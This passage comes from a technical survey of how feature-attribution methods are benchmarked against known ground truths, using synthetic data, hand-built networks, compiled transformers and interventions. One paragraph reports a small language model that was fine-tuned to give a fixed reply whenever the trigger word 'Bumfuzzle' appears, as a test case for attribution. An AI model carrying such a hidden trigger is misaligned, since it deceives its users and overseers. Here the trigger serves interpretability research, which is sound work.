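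One could relax the property to count any feature that becomes informative once the other features are known. The XOR tokens would then count, but so would x₂, which is highly informative about z once x₁ is known. Statistics alone can't separate the two cases. Suppose one program draws the first two tokens at random and labels the string positive if they differ. Another draws the label and the second token at random, then sets the first token so that the two differ exactly when the label is positive. In the second program the second token is noise, just like d, so by the logic of the suppressor example g would be (1, 0) for these two tokens instead of (0.5, 0.5). But both programs produce the same strings with the same labels equally often. A model trained on either would learn the same thing, and an attribution of (0.5, 0.5) would have a KL of 0 for the first program and 0.693 for the second.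 A data-based ground truth can therefore depend on causal structure that the data can't reveal. Haufe and colleagues would accept this, since they hold that interpreting a model properly requires knowing the causal structure behind its training data.

### From a rule to an answer key

A rule usually tells the researcher which features matter, but not how much each one does. Most benchmarks settle for a mask, which marks relevant features with 1 and the rest with 0, and then report the share of the attribution that falls inside it. A researcher who wants a divergence can spread g evenly over the mask. If a is the share inside, then

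KL(g‖e) ≥ log(1/a)

with equality when the method also spreads its weight evenly within the mask. Published shares can therefore be turned into a minimum KL.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, use masks to study suppressors in images. Each 64-by-64-pixel image contains tetrominoes (shapes made of four blocks) on a noisy background. In the simplest task, the model has to tell a T near the top left from an L near the bottom right. The mask covers both places, because an empty corner is as informative as a filled one. Of the other three tasks, one multiplies the shape into the background instead of adding it, another moves and rotates the shape, and the last includes both shapes and bases the label on whether they have the same sign, another form of XOR. No single pixel is associated with the label in the last task, so Clark and colleagues also allow features that are linked to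 the label "by construction".

Smoothing the background noise created suppressors. It gave neighboring pixels similar noise, so a pixel just outside a shape carried information about the noise on the shape. On the simplest task, accuracy rose from about 90% to nearly 100% with the smoothed background, even though the shapes were fainter, as would be expected if the models learned to cancel the noise.

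Sixteen attribution methods, applied to three kinds of model, mostly scored worse on the smoothed backgrounds. When the shapes moved and rotated, and also in the XOR task, a simple edge-detection filter that doesn't use the model at all beat nearly all of them. This result counts against the methods, but part of the drop probably comes from the same effect as in the suppressor example, here across 4,096 pixels. A model that cancels noise does depend on the pixels around the shape, and a method that reports this scores lower for doing so. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) follows up by examining whether removing the correlations from the images makes the attributions match the shapes better.

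*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a Python package that builds time-series tasks of this kind. Each series is the sum of a background, such as random noise or a seasonal pattern, and a planted feature, such as a peak, that occupies a limited window. The package records the window as the mask. In Baer's example, each series has 100 steps, and one class contains a smooth pulse and the other a burst of waves, each in a randomly placed window of 30 steps. The package computes eight scores, including the share of the attribution that falls inside the window, but none of them is a divergence. In Baer's example, a uniform attribution would have a KL divergence of log(100/30), or 1.204.

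*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a library that assigns a value to each feature instead of using a mask. The library draws features from a known distribution, often a Gaussian with the same correlation ρ between every pair of features, and computes labels with a rule such as a weighted sum. After training a model, it calculates Shapley values in which v(S) is the model's expected output given the features in S. These expectations are hard to estimate on real data, because few or no examples match a given combination of values, but with a known distribution they can be calculated from a formula. For example, if two standardized Gaussian features have correlation ρ, then x₁ given x₂ has mean ρx₂ and variance 1 − ρ².

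The benchmark scores a method by the correlation between its attributions and these Shapley values. For a network trained on a nonlinear task with ρ = 0.5, the correlation was 0.930 for SHAPR, a version of SHAP designed for dependent features, 0.810 for SHAP and 0.711 for LIME. A method called breakDown scored −0.127, worse than random weights, yet it came first on another of the five scores in the same test. SHAPR's high correlation shows that it approximates these Shapley values well, as its designers intended, but is little evidence that they are the right target. The library's strength is that it can vary ρ alone. On a linear task, most methods scored above 0.9 on a removal-based measure when the features were independent, while LIME's score fell by as much as 90% when ρ reached 0.99.

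These Shapley values depend on both the data and the model, and they can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model returns x₁, and a second feature, x₂, is correlated with x₁ at ρ = 0.5. At the input (1, 1), knowing only x₂ raises the expected output from 0 to 0.5, so the Shapley values are (0.75, 0.25). Scored against these values, an attribution of (1, 0), which describes the model exactly, would have an infinite KL divergence. The library can also treat the features as independent, which gives (1, 0). Its designers recommend the independent version for explaining why a model turned down a loan, and the correlated version for learning about the data.

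Two data-based answer keys can contradict each other. In the suppressor example with z = 1 and d = −1, x₁ is 0, which on its own provides no information about z if the noise is symmetric. The Shapley values that XAI-Bench would compute for x₁ − x₂ are then (0.5, 0.5), but under the statistical association property x₂ should receive no attribution.

### Whether the model learned the rule

The main objection to this view is that a trained model may solve the task with other cues. For example, if "deeply" always comes before "touching", the model may rely on either word. For this reason, AttributionLab, which introduces a benchmark with hand-built networks, rejects designs that control only the data. The usual reply is that if the planted feature is the only difference between the classes and the model is accurate on new data, it must have learned to use that feature.

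In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) make this reply for a set of images with six kinds of geometric shapes. They paste the shapes onto crowded scenes from *Where's Waldo?*, using the same backgrounds for every class and different ones for training and testing. All their networks reach about 99% accuracy, so they conclude that the classification depends on the shape.

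This is reasonable, but it assumes that the program introduced no other differences between the classes. Baer warns that a program may do so by accident. Suppose each series consists of 100 steps of noise. In one class the program adds 3 to a window of 30 steps, and in the other it adds a wave that averages zero. The program then subtracts the mean from each series, as is routine. This lowers every step in the first class by about 0.9, so the 70 steps outside the window reveal the class. Accuracy on new data wouldn't expose the flaw, because the new data would contain it too. A better test is to train a second model on only the steps outside the window and check that it does no better than guessing.

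Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a similar problem in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds, where the background matched the class perfectly and was treated as the true attribution. A model trained on those images was accurate when given only the background and also when given only the animal, so its accuracy couldn't show which of the two it normally relied on.

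Their own design makes it possible to prove that a model uses a particular feature. They take ordinary photographs of two bird species, keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that relies only on the original picture then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). Next, they change part of the picture according to the new label, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image. A model that beats the limit must be using the change. With r = 0.5, the original picture gives no information about the new label, and a model that guessed would have less than one chance in 10⁴⁰ of getting 95% of 200 test images right. The mask includes every place where a change could appear, even in images without one, because a missing watermark also gives information about the label.

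Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way with five kinds of change, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods reliably put nearly all its weight on the altered region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its weight on regions that covered 40% of the image. If g is spread evenly over the region, a weight of 69% gives a KL divergence of at least 0.371, compared with 0.916 for an attribution spread evenly over the whole image.

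Attention did much worse on text. In randomly labeled beer reviews, Zhou and colleagues changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The model reached 97% accuracy, but articles received only 8.6% of the attention, although they made up 7.9% of the words. The minimum KL is about 2.45, barely below the uniform attribution's 2.54. (The network mixes information from neighboring words before it computes attention, so weight on another word may still draw on an article.)

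This design gives a certain answer only if it makes the original labels meaningless. With r = 0.8, a perfect model could use the bird as well as the watermark, so Zhou and colleagues can say only that the watermark's Shapley share should be at least 0.7. As the task becomes more like a natural one, g becomes less precise.

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, check accuracy in more detail. Their benchmark, SMERF, consists of black images that may contain a letter A or B, a large box and a small box, which makes twelve combinations. The labels follow one of seven rules. Two are simple, such as "positive if the large box is present", and five are more complex, such as "if the large box is present, go by the small box; otherwise go by the letter". Kim and colleagues test each network on new images of every combination. Many combinations differ in only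 one object, so near-perfect accuracy on all of them shows which objects change the prediction. This is stronger evidence than a single average accuracy, and it is close to intervening on the model's input.

Under the simple rules, most of the tested methods put more than half of their weight on the right object on average. Under the complex rules, only one variant of LRP did so for every combination, and only for one rule. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object in the image regardless of the rule. The answer key is also incomplete. If the rule requires both boxes and only the large one is present, the label is negative because the small box is missing. The boxes appear at random positions, so the missing one has no pixels to receive credit. The key marks nothing as relevant in such images, and no divergence can be computed.

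Kim and colleagues also found that methods did worse as more objects appeared, even when the extra objects had no effect on the label. More recent work suggests that visibility explains much of this. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings: with a faint watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, and on none. Networks trained in the first setting clearly relied on the watermark, since their AUROC, a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped being informative. Yet for all five attribution methods, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3% of the variation in how much importance its area received, while whether the test image contained a watermark explained more than 45%.

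Some of the importance given to an uninformative watermark may be deserved. Networks that had never seen one in training also became less accurate when it appeared, so it must have affected their output. But this effect doesn't easily explain the contrast between 3% and 45%. A method can score highly on a planted feature, such as a white box, just by responding to whatever is conspicuous. A high score therefore doesn't mean much unless the benchmark also includes irrelevant features that are equally easy to see, as SMERF does.

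A model's accuracy can show that it uses the planted region, and in the design by Zhou and colleagues it does so almost beyond doubt, but it doesn't show that the model uses nothing else. One of their changes brightens part of the image. A model can best detect this by comparing that part with the rest of the picture, which cancels differences in the original lighting just as x₂ cancels d. Some of the weight that SHAP put outside the altered region may therefore have accurately described the network.

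Accuracy is also weak evidence of how a model divides importance within the region. Clark, Wilming and Haufe concede that a model may recognize a tetromino from only some of its pixels and be equally correct. If a model used only one of the four blocks, an accurate attribution would have a perfect share of 1 inside the mask, but its JS divergence from an evenly spread g would be 0.380 and its KL divergence would be infinite. High accuracy therefore justifies scoring methods by their share inside a mask much better than it justifies scoring them by a divergence.

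Using the data-generating rule as the true attribution works best when the model needs every relevant feature. In the XOR task, perfect accuracy proves that a model uses both of the first two tokens, since either one alone would leave it guessing. But the equal split of attribution between them is inferred from the symmetry of the rule. Accuracy only tests inputs of 0 and 1, while integrated gradients also depends on how the network behaves between those values, where it may treat the two tokens differently.

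## The view that the true attribution must be built into the network

A trained network may not have learned the intended rule, so an attribution that differs from a data-based g doesn't prove that the method is at fault. Some researchers conclude that the only way to remove this doubt is to set the network's weights by hand, instead of training it, and derive g from the design. If a method's attribution then differs from g, the method should be at fault.

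### Two networks that always agree

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) built four small networks this way. An LSTM reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory that internal switches called gates can update or clear. One of Hao's networks decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. Another predicts which closing bracket a string such as "[([]" needs next. The other two check whether a string contains any of the ordered pairs ab, bc, cd and dc, whose letters need not be adjacent. These two use different methods, but both classify every string correctly.

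The first of these two networks uses seven counters. Four record how often each letter has appeared, and the other three record how many b's, c's and d's complete a pair with an earlier letter. The network outputs yes if any of those three is above zero. The second network simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves from one state to another as it reads. After each letter, the network's memory holds only the current state and the latest letter.

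In the string "aacb", the relevant letters are the two a's and the b. Occlusion, which here replaces a letter with a vector of zeros, gives the wrong attribution for both networks. In the counting network, removing one a leaves the other to complete the pair, so neither gets credit and the attribution is (0, 0, 0, 1). In the automaton network, a vector of zeros erases the memory, and the network processes the following letters as if the string had just begun. Occluding the c therefore also erases both a's and changes the answer to no, so the c gets credit. Occluding the first a changes nothing, because the network still processes "acb". The attribution is (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

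Hao specifies which letters are relevant but not how much each one matters. If g gives the three letters equal shares, both attributions have an infinite KL divergence, and their JS divergences are 0.318 and 0.231. A uniform attribution does better on both measures, with a KL of 0.288 and a JS of 0.096.

Missing the a's is clearly a flaw in the method, because occlusion is known to underrate redundant features. The credit for the c is more debatable, since a vector of zeros is not a letter and occlusion correctly measured the network's response to it. Because Hao knew the weights, he could trace the error to the baseline, which would have been much harder in a trained network. But the weights don't determine how to divide the credit. The shares could be equal, whereas Shapley values would be (⅙, ⅙, 0, ⅔), because the network needs the b but only one of the a's.

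Hao tested four other methods: the gradient, gradient × input (which multiplies each slope by the feature's value), integrated gradients and LRP. He reports in his abstract that all five methods failed. Each did fail on at least one network, but gradient × input and integrated gradients fully matched his expectations on the task of comparing a's with b's. On the bracket network, LRP found the matching bracket, but the three gradient-based methods returned only zeros, which leaves no distribution to compare with g.

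In a deletion test on the two pair-finding networks, Hao removed letters in order of attribution until no pair was left. The best possible order required removing 42.7% of the string on average, and a random order required removing 96.1%. Integrated gradients came close to the best order on the counting network, at 47.5%, but was hardly better than random on the automaton network, at 94.9%. Deleting a letter from these strings always leaves a valid string, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the difference. Hao points out that in practice nobody knows which kind of computation a trained network performs, or therefore whether a given method suits it.

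### Pairing the network with its data

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, argue that researchers need to design both the network and the data. They start from what Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many models can be equally accurate on the same data while using different information. To show this, they trained a network on two images. One had a rectangle in the center and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other had a round shape in the center and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did when shown only the shapes near the edges, but it did no better than guessing when shown only the central shapes. A benchmark that counted both shapes in each image as relevant would have used the wrong g.

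This refutes the claim that perfect accuracy guarantees the intended solution. But it is weak evidence about how often the problem occurs, because benchmarks that rely on the data alone usually have thousands of varied images and test the network on new ones.

The main hand-built network in AttributionLab names the most common color in an image. Each image has four patches of different colors on a dark gray background, and about half the pixels in each patch are background gray too. The network first has to recognize colors, using ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The following expression is 1 if a whole number x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise:

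I₍>i₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

Subtracting two neighboring tests gives a detector for a single number N:

I_N(x) = ReLU(I₍>N−1₎(x) − I₍>N₎(x))

A color consists of three such numbers, so the detector for a color (R, G, B) is

C = ReLU(I_R(red) + I_G(green) + I_B(blue) − 2)

which is 1 only when all three match. Later layers count the detections of each color, and a softmax turns the counts into probabilities. In the true attribution, each pixel of the winning color has a value of 1, each pixel of the other three colors has −1 because it makes the winner less likely, and background pixels have 0.

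Zhang and colleagues score methods by precision and recall instead of a divergence. Precision is the share of the total attribution that falls on relevant pixels. Recall is the average strength of the attribution on those pixels, scaled so that the strongest pixel has a value of 1. A method fails if the harmonic mean of the two, called F₁, is below 0.5. This threshold is low, because a method with perfect recall passes even if two thirds of its attribution falls on irrelevant pixels. Its KL divergence from an evenly spread g would then be at least log 3, or 1.099.

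Several methods passed only under certain conditions:

- DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the right pixels but often got their signs wrong. It passed when the score ignored signs and failed when positive and negative pixels counted separately. A divergence computed from absolute values would have missed this.
- LIME first divides an image into segments and treats each one as a single feature. It failed with one segmentation algorithm and passed with two others.
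- Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with a black baseline, the usual default, and passed with the background gray, although the two colors look almost the same.
- GradCAM, which builds a coarse heat map from a network's internal activations, passed on positive contributions, the only kind it is designed to find.

The result for integrated gradients is less impressive than it looks, because the method multiplies by x − b, which is zero for every background pixel if the baseline b is the background color. No attribution can then fall on the background, whatever the network computes, so a network with random weights would also give perfect precision if the score ignored signs.

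The values in g are also open to question. Suppose the four colors have 120, 110, 90 and 60 pixels. Removing a pixel of the second color affects the winner's probability about 500 million times as much as removing one of the third, because softmax is exponential in the counts, but g gives both pixels a value of −1. If we take absolute values, an attribution that measured each pixel's effect on the probability exactly would have a KL of about 12.5, while a uniform attribution over a 224 by 224 pixel image would have only 4.9. For occlusion, Zhang and colleagues use the counts before the softmax. The other colors don't affect the winner's count, so their pixels should have a value of 0. The correct g for a hand-built network therefore depends on which output the researcher chooses to explain.

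AttributionLab is also useful for checking the standard tests that delete or insert pixels. Zhang and colleagues built one version of the network that ignores unfamiliar colors and another in which such colors disrupt the counts at random, much as unfamiliar inputs can upset a trained network. They then ranked eight methods by F₁ and by the deletion and insertion tests. For the version that ignores unfamiliar colors, the rank correlation with F₁ was 0.61 for deletion and 0.42 for insertion. For the other version, it fell to 0.47 for deletion and 0.02 for insertion. Eight methods are too few for precise correlations, but the drop supports the worry that these tests partly measure a network's reaction to unfamiliar images.

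### One behavior at a time

A single elaborate network makes it hard to see which part of the computation a method can't handle. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) borrow the idea of a unit test from software engineering, where each test checks one small piece of a program. Each of their hand-built networks for tabular data isolates one behavior. In one network, a feature switches off the effect of another, as when a recent dose of a fever drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. In another, one feature changes the weight of a second. The benchmark usually derives g by setting features to zero and recording the change in the output. It scores methods by mean squared error, so lower is better.

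Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The methods in the table below all had an error of 0.000 on a hand-built network that only computes a weighted sum, but they differed on the two behaviors just described.

| Method | Cancellation, hand-built | Cancellation, trained | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 |
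| Gradient × input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |

The cancellation results depend partly on the score used. For example, a network might output 0 when a second feature c is 1, and x otherwise. At x = 1 and c = 1, the benchmark's rule gives x an attribution of 1 and c an attribution of −1. Shapley values are half as large, at 0.5 and −0.5. Gradient-based methods can return 0 for both, because the cancellation moves the hidden units to where their slope is zero. Squared error penalizes the Shapley values for their size, but a divergence computed from absolute values would give them a perfect score and couldn't score the zeros at all.

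In the interaction task, g depends on the order in which the benchmark removes features. Suppose the output is x when c = 0 and 3x when c = 1, so it is 3 at x = 1 and c = 1. The benchmark removes x first, which takes the output to 0, and then removes c, which changes nothing, so g is (3, 0). Shapley values average over both orders and give (2, 1). After rescaling, exact Shapley values would have a KL divergence of 0.405 from g, even though they contain no error about the network.

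Integrated gradients returns (3, 0) for a network that switches to the larger weight as soon as c rises above zero, and (2, 1) for one that changes the weight gradually. This difference may be why the method's error on the interaction task rose from 0.000 on the hand-built network to 0.084 on the trained one, close to the error of sampled Shapley values. KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values, so its larger errors probably come from using too few samples.

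Another network tests whether methods credit a feature whose value of zero is meaningful, such as a heart rate of zero. Lee and colleagues write that a good method should give such a feature a nonzero attribution. But their rule for g removes a feature by setting it to zero, so a feature that is already zero gets a true attribution of zero. Most methods scored a perfect 0.000 on the hand-built version, probably because they use the same baseline and so also give the feature an attribution of zero.

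XAI-Units is most convincing as a way to find errors in software. One network has features that add the same amount to the score of every class. Such additions don't change the softmax output, so these features can't affect the prediction and should get no attribution. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the popular library Captum, gave them a mean squared attribution of 62.9. DeepLIFT's inventors recommend explaining the scores before the softmax and then normalizing, which means subtracting each feature's average contribution across classes. Captum normalized when the user explained the softmax output, but not when the user explained the scores before it. After Lee and colleagues corrected this, the error fell to 0.000. On the trained network the uncorrected version had an error of 0.002, so a benchmark with only trained networks would probably have missed the problem.

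Nobody can write a full language model by hand, so for text Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small one to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contains the word "Bumfuzzle". They made a second version that responds to the word more reliably but is worse at other tasks. Removing one token at a time put a lot of attribution on the trigger word in the second version (a score of 1.000) but very little in the first (0.078). Without knowing how each version computes its reply, it is hard to say how much of this gap is due to errors in the method.

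### Programs compiled into transformers

Setting weights by hand is slow, and neither Hao's networks nor those in AttributionLab are transformers. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automates the work with a compiler that turns a readable program into transformer weights. The researcher writes the program in RASP, a small language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Tracr turns the program into a graph of operations and works out every value each variable can take. It converts operations on single positions into feedforward layers and operations that move information between positions into attention. It then arranges these parts into layers, gives each variable its own directions in the network's internal memory so that no two overlap, and writes out the weights.

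One of their examples computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For "xacx" the outputs are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. One layer marks each x with a 1, and an attention layer averages the marks. At the last position, changing either x to an a lowers the output from ½ to ¼, while changing the c to an a has no effect, so a natural choice for g is (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5). The attention weights at that position are 0.25 each, because the average must include every letter. Used as an attribution, these weights have a KL of 0.693, the same as a uniform guess. Even here, g depends on how absence is defined, because deleting the a, instead of changing it to another letter, would raise the output from ½ to ⅔.

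Tracr would suit a benchmark of input attributions. Lindner and colleagues list gradient-based attribution among the methods that researchers could test with it, but no published study seems to have done so. Researchers have mostly used compiled models to study internal components. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits, the internal parts that carry out a task, and tests methods for finding those circuits. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two programs that detect the letters ab in a row, one by checking the pair jointly and the other by checking each letter separately. Their outputs match at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of up to four a's and b's, but the study uses them to test interventions on internal components. A benchmark could use the same pair to check whether an attribution method gives different answers for networks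 that behave identically, as Hao's two networks did for occlusion.

### Whether hand-set weights are a fair test

The main objection to hand-built networks is that they differ from trained ones in ways that affect attribution methods, such as having sharp thresholds. AttributionLab's detector for orange, RGB (255, 127, 0), responds only when the input is almost exactly that color. On the straight line from the gray background to orange, its output stays at zero until the last 1/362 of the path and then jumps to 1. Software that approximates integrated gradients by measuring the slope at the midpoints of 50 equal steps would miss the jump. A trained network would probably respond more gradually.

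Saturated units are another difference. A unit is saturated when its output is so close to its limit that small changes in the input barely affect it. Hao varied how firmly the gates of his counting network stay open and tested LRP on 1,000 strings that each begin with a stretch containing equal numbers of a's and b's. At the lowest setting, the network was 90.1% accurate and LRP gave that stretch no attribution in 0.2% of cases. This rose to 22% at a higher setting, where the network was 100% accurate, and to 99.8% at the highest. How often LRP failed therefore depended heavily on a design choice that, beyond a certain point, did not affect accuracy.

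The cancellation results in XAI-Units support the same conclusion. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had about three times as much error on the hand-built network as on the trained one, and sampled Shapley values ranked first on the hand-built network but third on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread a cancellation over many units, so fewer of the gradients vanish. They acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not apply to real ones.

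Compiled transformers, by contrast, may be too easy a test. Tracr keeps each variable in its own directions, while trained networks often store several variables in overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues warn that an interpretability tool could exploit this separation, and they recommend treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They add that some methods might rely on properties that only real models have, so failure on a compiled model could also be misleading. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) likewise cautions that findings on Tracr models may not generalize to trained ones.

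Making hand-built networks more realistic can remove the certainty about how they work that justifies using them. Lindner and colleagues used training to compress a compiled model's variables into fewer dimensions. A model that sorts numbers remained almost perfectly accurate, but its internal values no longer matched the original's, apparently because it encoded each number's target position differently. The program therefore no longer described the model exactly. *InterpBench* instead trains its transformers to follow compiled circuits, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) translates compiled models into transformers whose weights are distributed like those of trained ones. Either approach could make an attribution benchmark more realistic, as long as researchers check that the new network still computes what the program specifies.

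Defenders of hand-built networks reply that a method advertised as working on any network should work on these too. Zhang and colleagues formalize this by calling a method faithful for a class of networks F, at a threshold γ, if it scores at least γ on every network in F. A lower score on any one network is therefore enough to refute the claim, but passing on one network doesn't prove that the method would pass on the rest.

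The logic is sound, but how much it proves depends on what F contains. If F includes every network that a method can run on, Hao's automaton is a fair counterexample. If a method's inventors claim only that it works on networks produced by training, critics have to show that a hand-built network resembles those. Zhang and colleagues try to do this with standard layers, a realistic number of parameters and, in one version, partly random weights, though they concede that the resemblance is incomplete. They also ran the methods on an ordinary trained image classifier, where DeepSHAP again gave opposite signs to neighboring pixels of similar color. This suggests that the sign errors aren't limited to the hand-built network, but it can't confirm that the attributions were wrong, because no one knows the correct signs for that classifier.

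## The view that the true attribution must be measured by intervention

A trained network may not follow the rule behind its data, and a hand-built network may not resemble the ones people use. Some researchers avoid both problems by training an ordinary network and experimenting on it. They remove one component of the input, record how much the output changes, and treat that change as the component's true importance:

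gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without component j)

A component can be a single feature or a group of them, such as all the pixels in a bird's wing.

### The case for measuring

A measured g describes how the network behaves, even if the network makes many mistakes or did not learn the intended rule. If a network relies on "deeply" instead of "touching", removing "deeply" changes the output, so "deeply" receives the credit in g. In the suppressor example, setting x₂ to zero changes the output, so x₂ also receives credit.

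Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend this treatment of missing features on causal grounds. Following Judea Pearl, they distinguish between observing a feature's value and setting it. If a model returns only x₁, observing a correlated x₂ provides information about the output, but setting x₂ does not change the output. They conclude that a method should fill in a dropped feature from its overall distribution, regardless of the values of the other features. They consider it a mistake to "improve" SHAP by taking the correlations into account, as some researchers have done.

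The usual objection to removal is that it creates inputs the network has never seen. Supporters of measurement reply that researchers can include such inputs in the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) does this with text models. Explanation methods can need thousands of model runs per prediction, too many to repeat throughout training, so the paper instead trains the models on texts with most of the words removed at random. The models then handled missing words much better at test time. The drawback is that g now describes a model trained on incomplete inputs, which may differ from the one people would otherwise have used.

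### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, designed a set of images for this purpose. A program renders cartoon birds from a body and five removable parts. Four beaks, three pairs of eyes, four kinds of feet, nine tails and six pairs of wings make 2,592 combinations, and 50 of these, picked at random, are the classes. Because the program draws every scene, it can draw the same bird again without its beak, instead of covering the beak with a gray patch.

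In half of the 50,000 training images, the program removes zero to five parts at random. A bird without a beak may fit several classes, so every class that has all the remaining parts counts as equally correct during training.

To score a method, Hesse and colleagues sum its attribution over the pixels of each of the five parts. They then compute the rank correlation ρ, rather than a divergence, between these sums and the five measured drops in the pre-softmax output for the bird's class. They report (1 + ρ)/2, so 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0.5 means they are uncorrelated.

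Rank correlation is a much looser test than KL divergence. If the drops have shares of (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.075, 0.05), an attribution of (0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18) has a perfect rank correlation because it puts the parts in the right order. Its KL divergence is 0.262, not much better than the uniform attribution's 0.312.

Even so, most methods did poorly. On ResNet-50, a widely used image network, integrated gradients scored 0.59, RISE 0.56, GradCAM 0.55 and gradient × input 0.54, so the best of these had a rank correlation of 0.18. The highest score among the 24 combinations of method and network was 0.79, for RISE on a vision transformer. Integrated gradients did much better on tests of whether it picked out the parts that matter, scoring 0.86 on ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues conclude that existing methods tend to find the important areas but can't reliably measure how important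 each one is. Small differences between methods mean little, since retraining the same network changed the ranking score by up to 0.03.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which the real network may not do. They argue that some simplification is unavoidable because the only complete description of a network is the network itself. In FunnyBirds, though, the simplification leaves out a lot. Its 50 classes are drawn at random from 2,592 combinations of parts, so about two thirds of them should differ from every other class in at least two parts. A perfect classifier could still identify those birds with any single part removed, and its probabilities need not change at all.

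The protocol is still in use, for example in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026). A score also depends on how researchers convert an explanation into an importance value for each part. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024) revises this conversion for networks that explain a prediction by pointing to similar patches in the training images.

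Researchers cannot redraw an ordinary photograph with one part left out, so Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divide each image into 16 equal patches and blank them one at a time. They compare the drop in the model's output for each patch with the attribution in that patch. They avoid blanks that follow an object's outline, because the shape of the blank would still reveal the object.

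They first fine-tuned each network on images, half of which had one random patch blanked. This changed ResNet-50 only slightly. The probability it gave to the correct class moved by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and another standard network. Fine-tuning changed the top-ranked methods from GradCAM and its relatives to integrated gradients, although the rankings with and without it were similar overall, with a correlation of 0.89.

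The best method for explaining the fine-tuned ResNet-50 had a rank correlation of 0.25 with the measured drops. BagNet, a network designed to be easy to explain, reached 0.797 with its built-in attributions. BagNet classifies small patches of the image separately and then combines the results, so blanking a patch removes little more than that patch's contribution. The assumption that parts act separately is therefore nearly true of BagNet, which partly explains its high score.

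### A benchmark with three kinds of data

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* extended the FunnyBirds design to silhouettes, time series and tables, and scored attributions with KL divergence. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti say they want to identify the features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model relies on spurious correlations.

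They made the silhouettes by turning every pixel of the bird white and every other pixel black. A few classes differed only in color, so they kept 47 of the 50. They fine-tuned the last layers of a ResNet-50 on about 47,000 of these images, and it reached an F₁ of 0.89 on 470 others. To measure a part's importance, they turned its pixels black.

That step may bring back the problem of unfamiliar inputs. A bird's eye lies in front of its head, so turning the eye black leaves a hole in the head. If the program had redrawn the bird without eyes, the head would have filled the space. Unless the training images contain such holes, g partly measures the network's response to an unfamiliar image.

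Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti make each time series by tracing the outline of a bird's silhouette and recording the distance of each point from the bird's center, which gives a series of up to 1,251 steps. They remove parts from the image and trace the outline again. A classifier called MultiRocket, which applies random filters to the series and fits a linear model to the results, reached an F₁ of only 0.63. The authors argue that this low score doesn't weaken the test, because g comes from the model's behavior and not from the correct label. This follows from their definition and is an advantage over a data-based g.

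The table has three features, each with a value between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is positive when

0.5 · sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 · sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 · sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

A small network learned this with an F₁ of 0.98. Here the intervention lowers a feature by one step of 0.01 instead of removing it. This needs no baseline, and the altered input is always another valid row of the table. The table has only 101³ (about 1.03 million) possible rows and the dataset has about 4 million samples, so the network was probably trained on nearly all of the rows.

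The table below shows KL and similarity. Similarity adds up the smaller of the true and estimated shares for each feature, so 1 is a perfect match. LORE fits simple rules around one prediction, and T-SHAP is a version of SHAP for time series.

| Method | Images: similarity | Images: KL | Time series: similarity | Time series: KL | Table: similarity | Table: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 1.903 | – | – | 0.980 | 0.092 |
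| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 1.895 | – | – | 0.636 | 2.011 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 1.905 | – | – | 0.642 | 1.983 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 1.217 | 0.442 | 0.907 | 0.560 | 3.806 |
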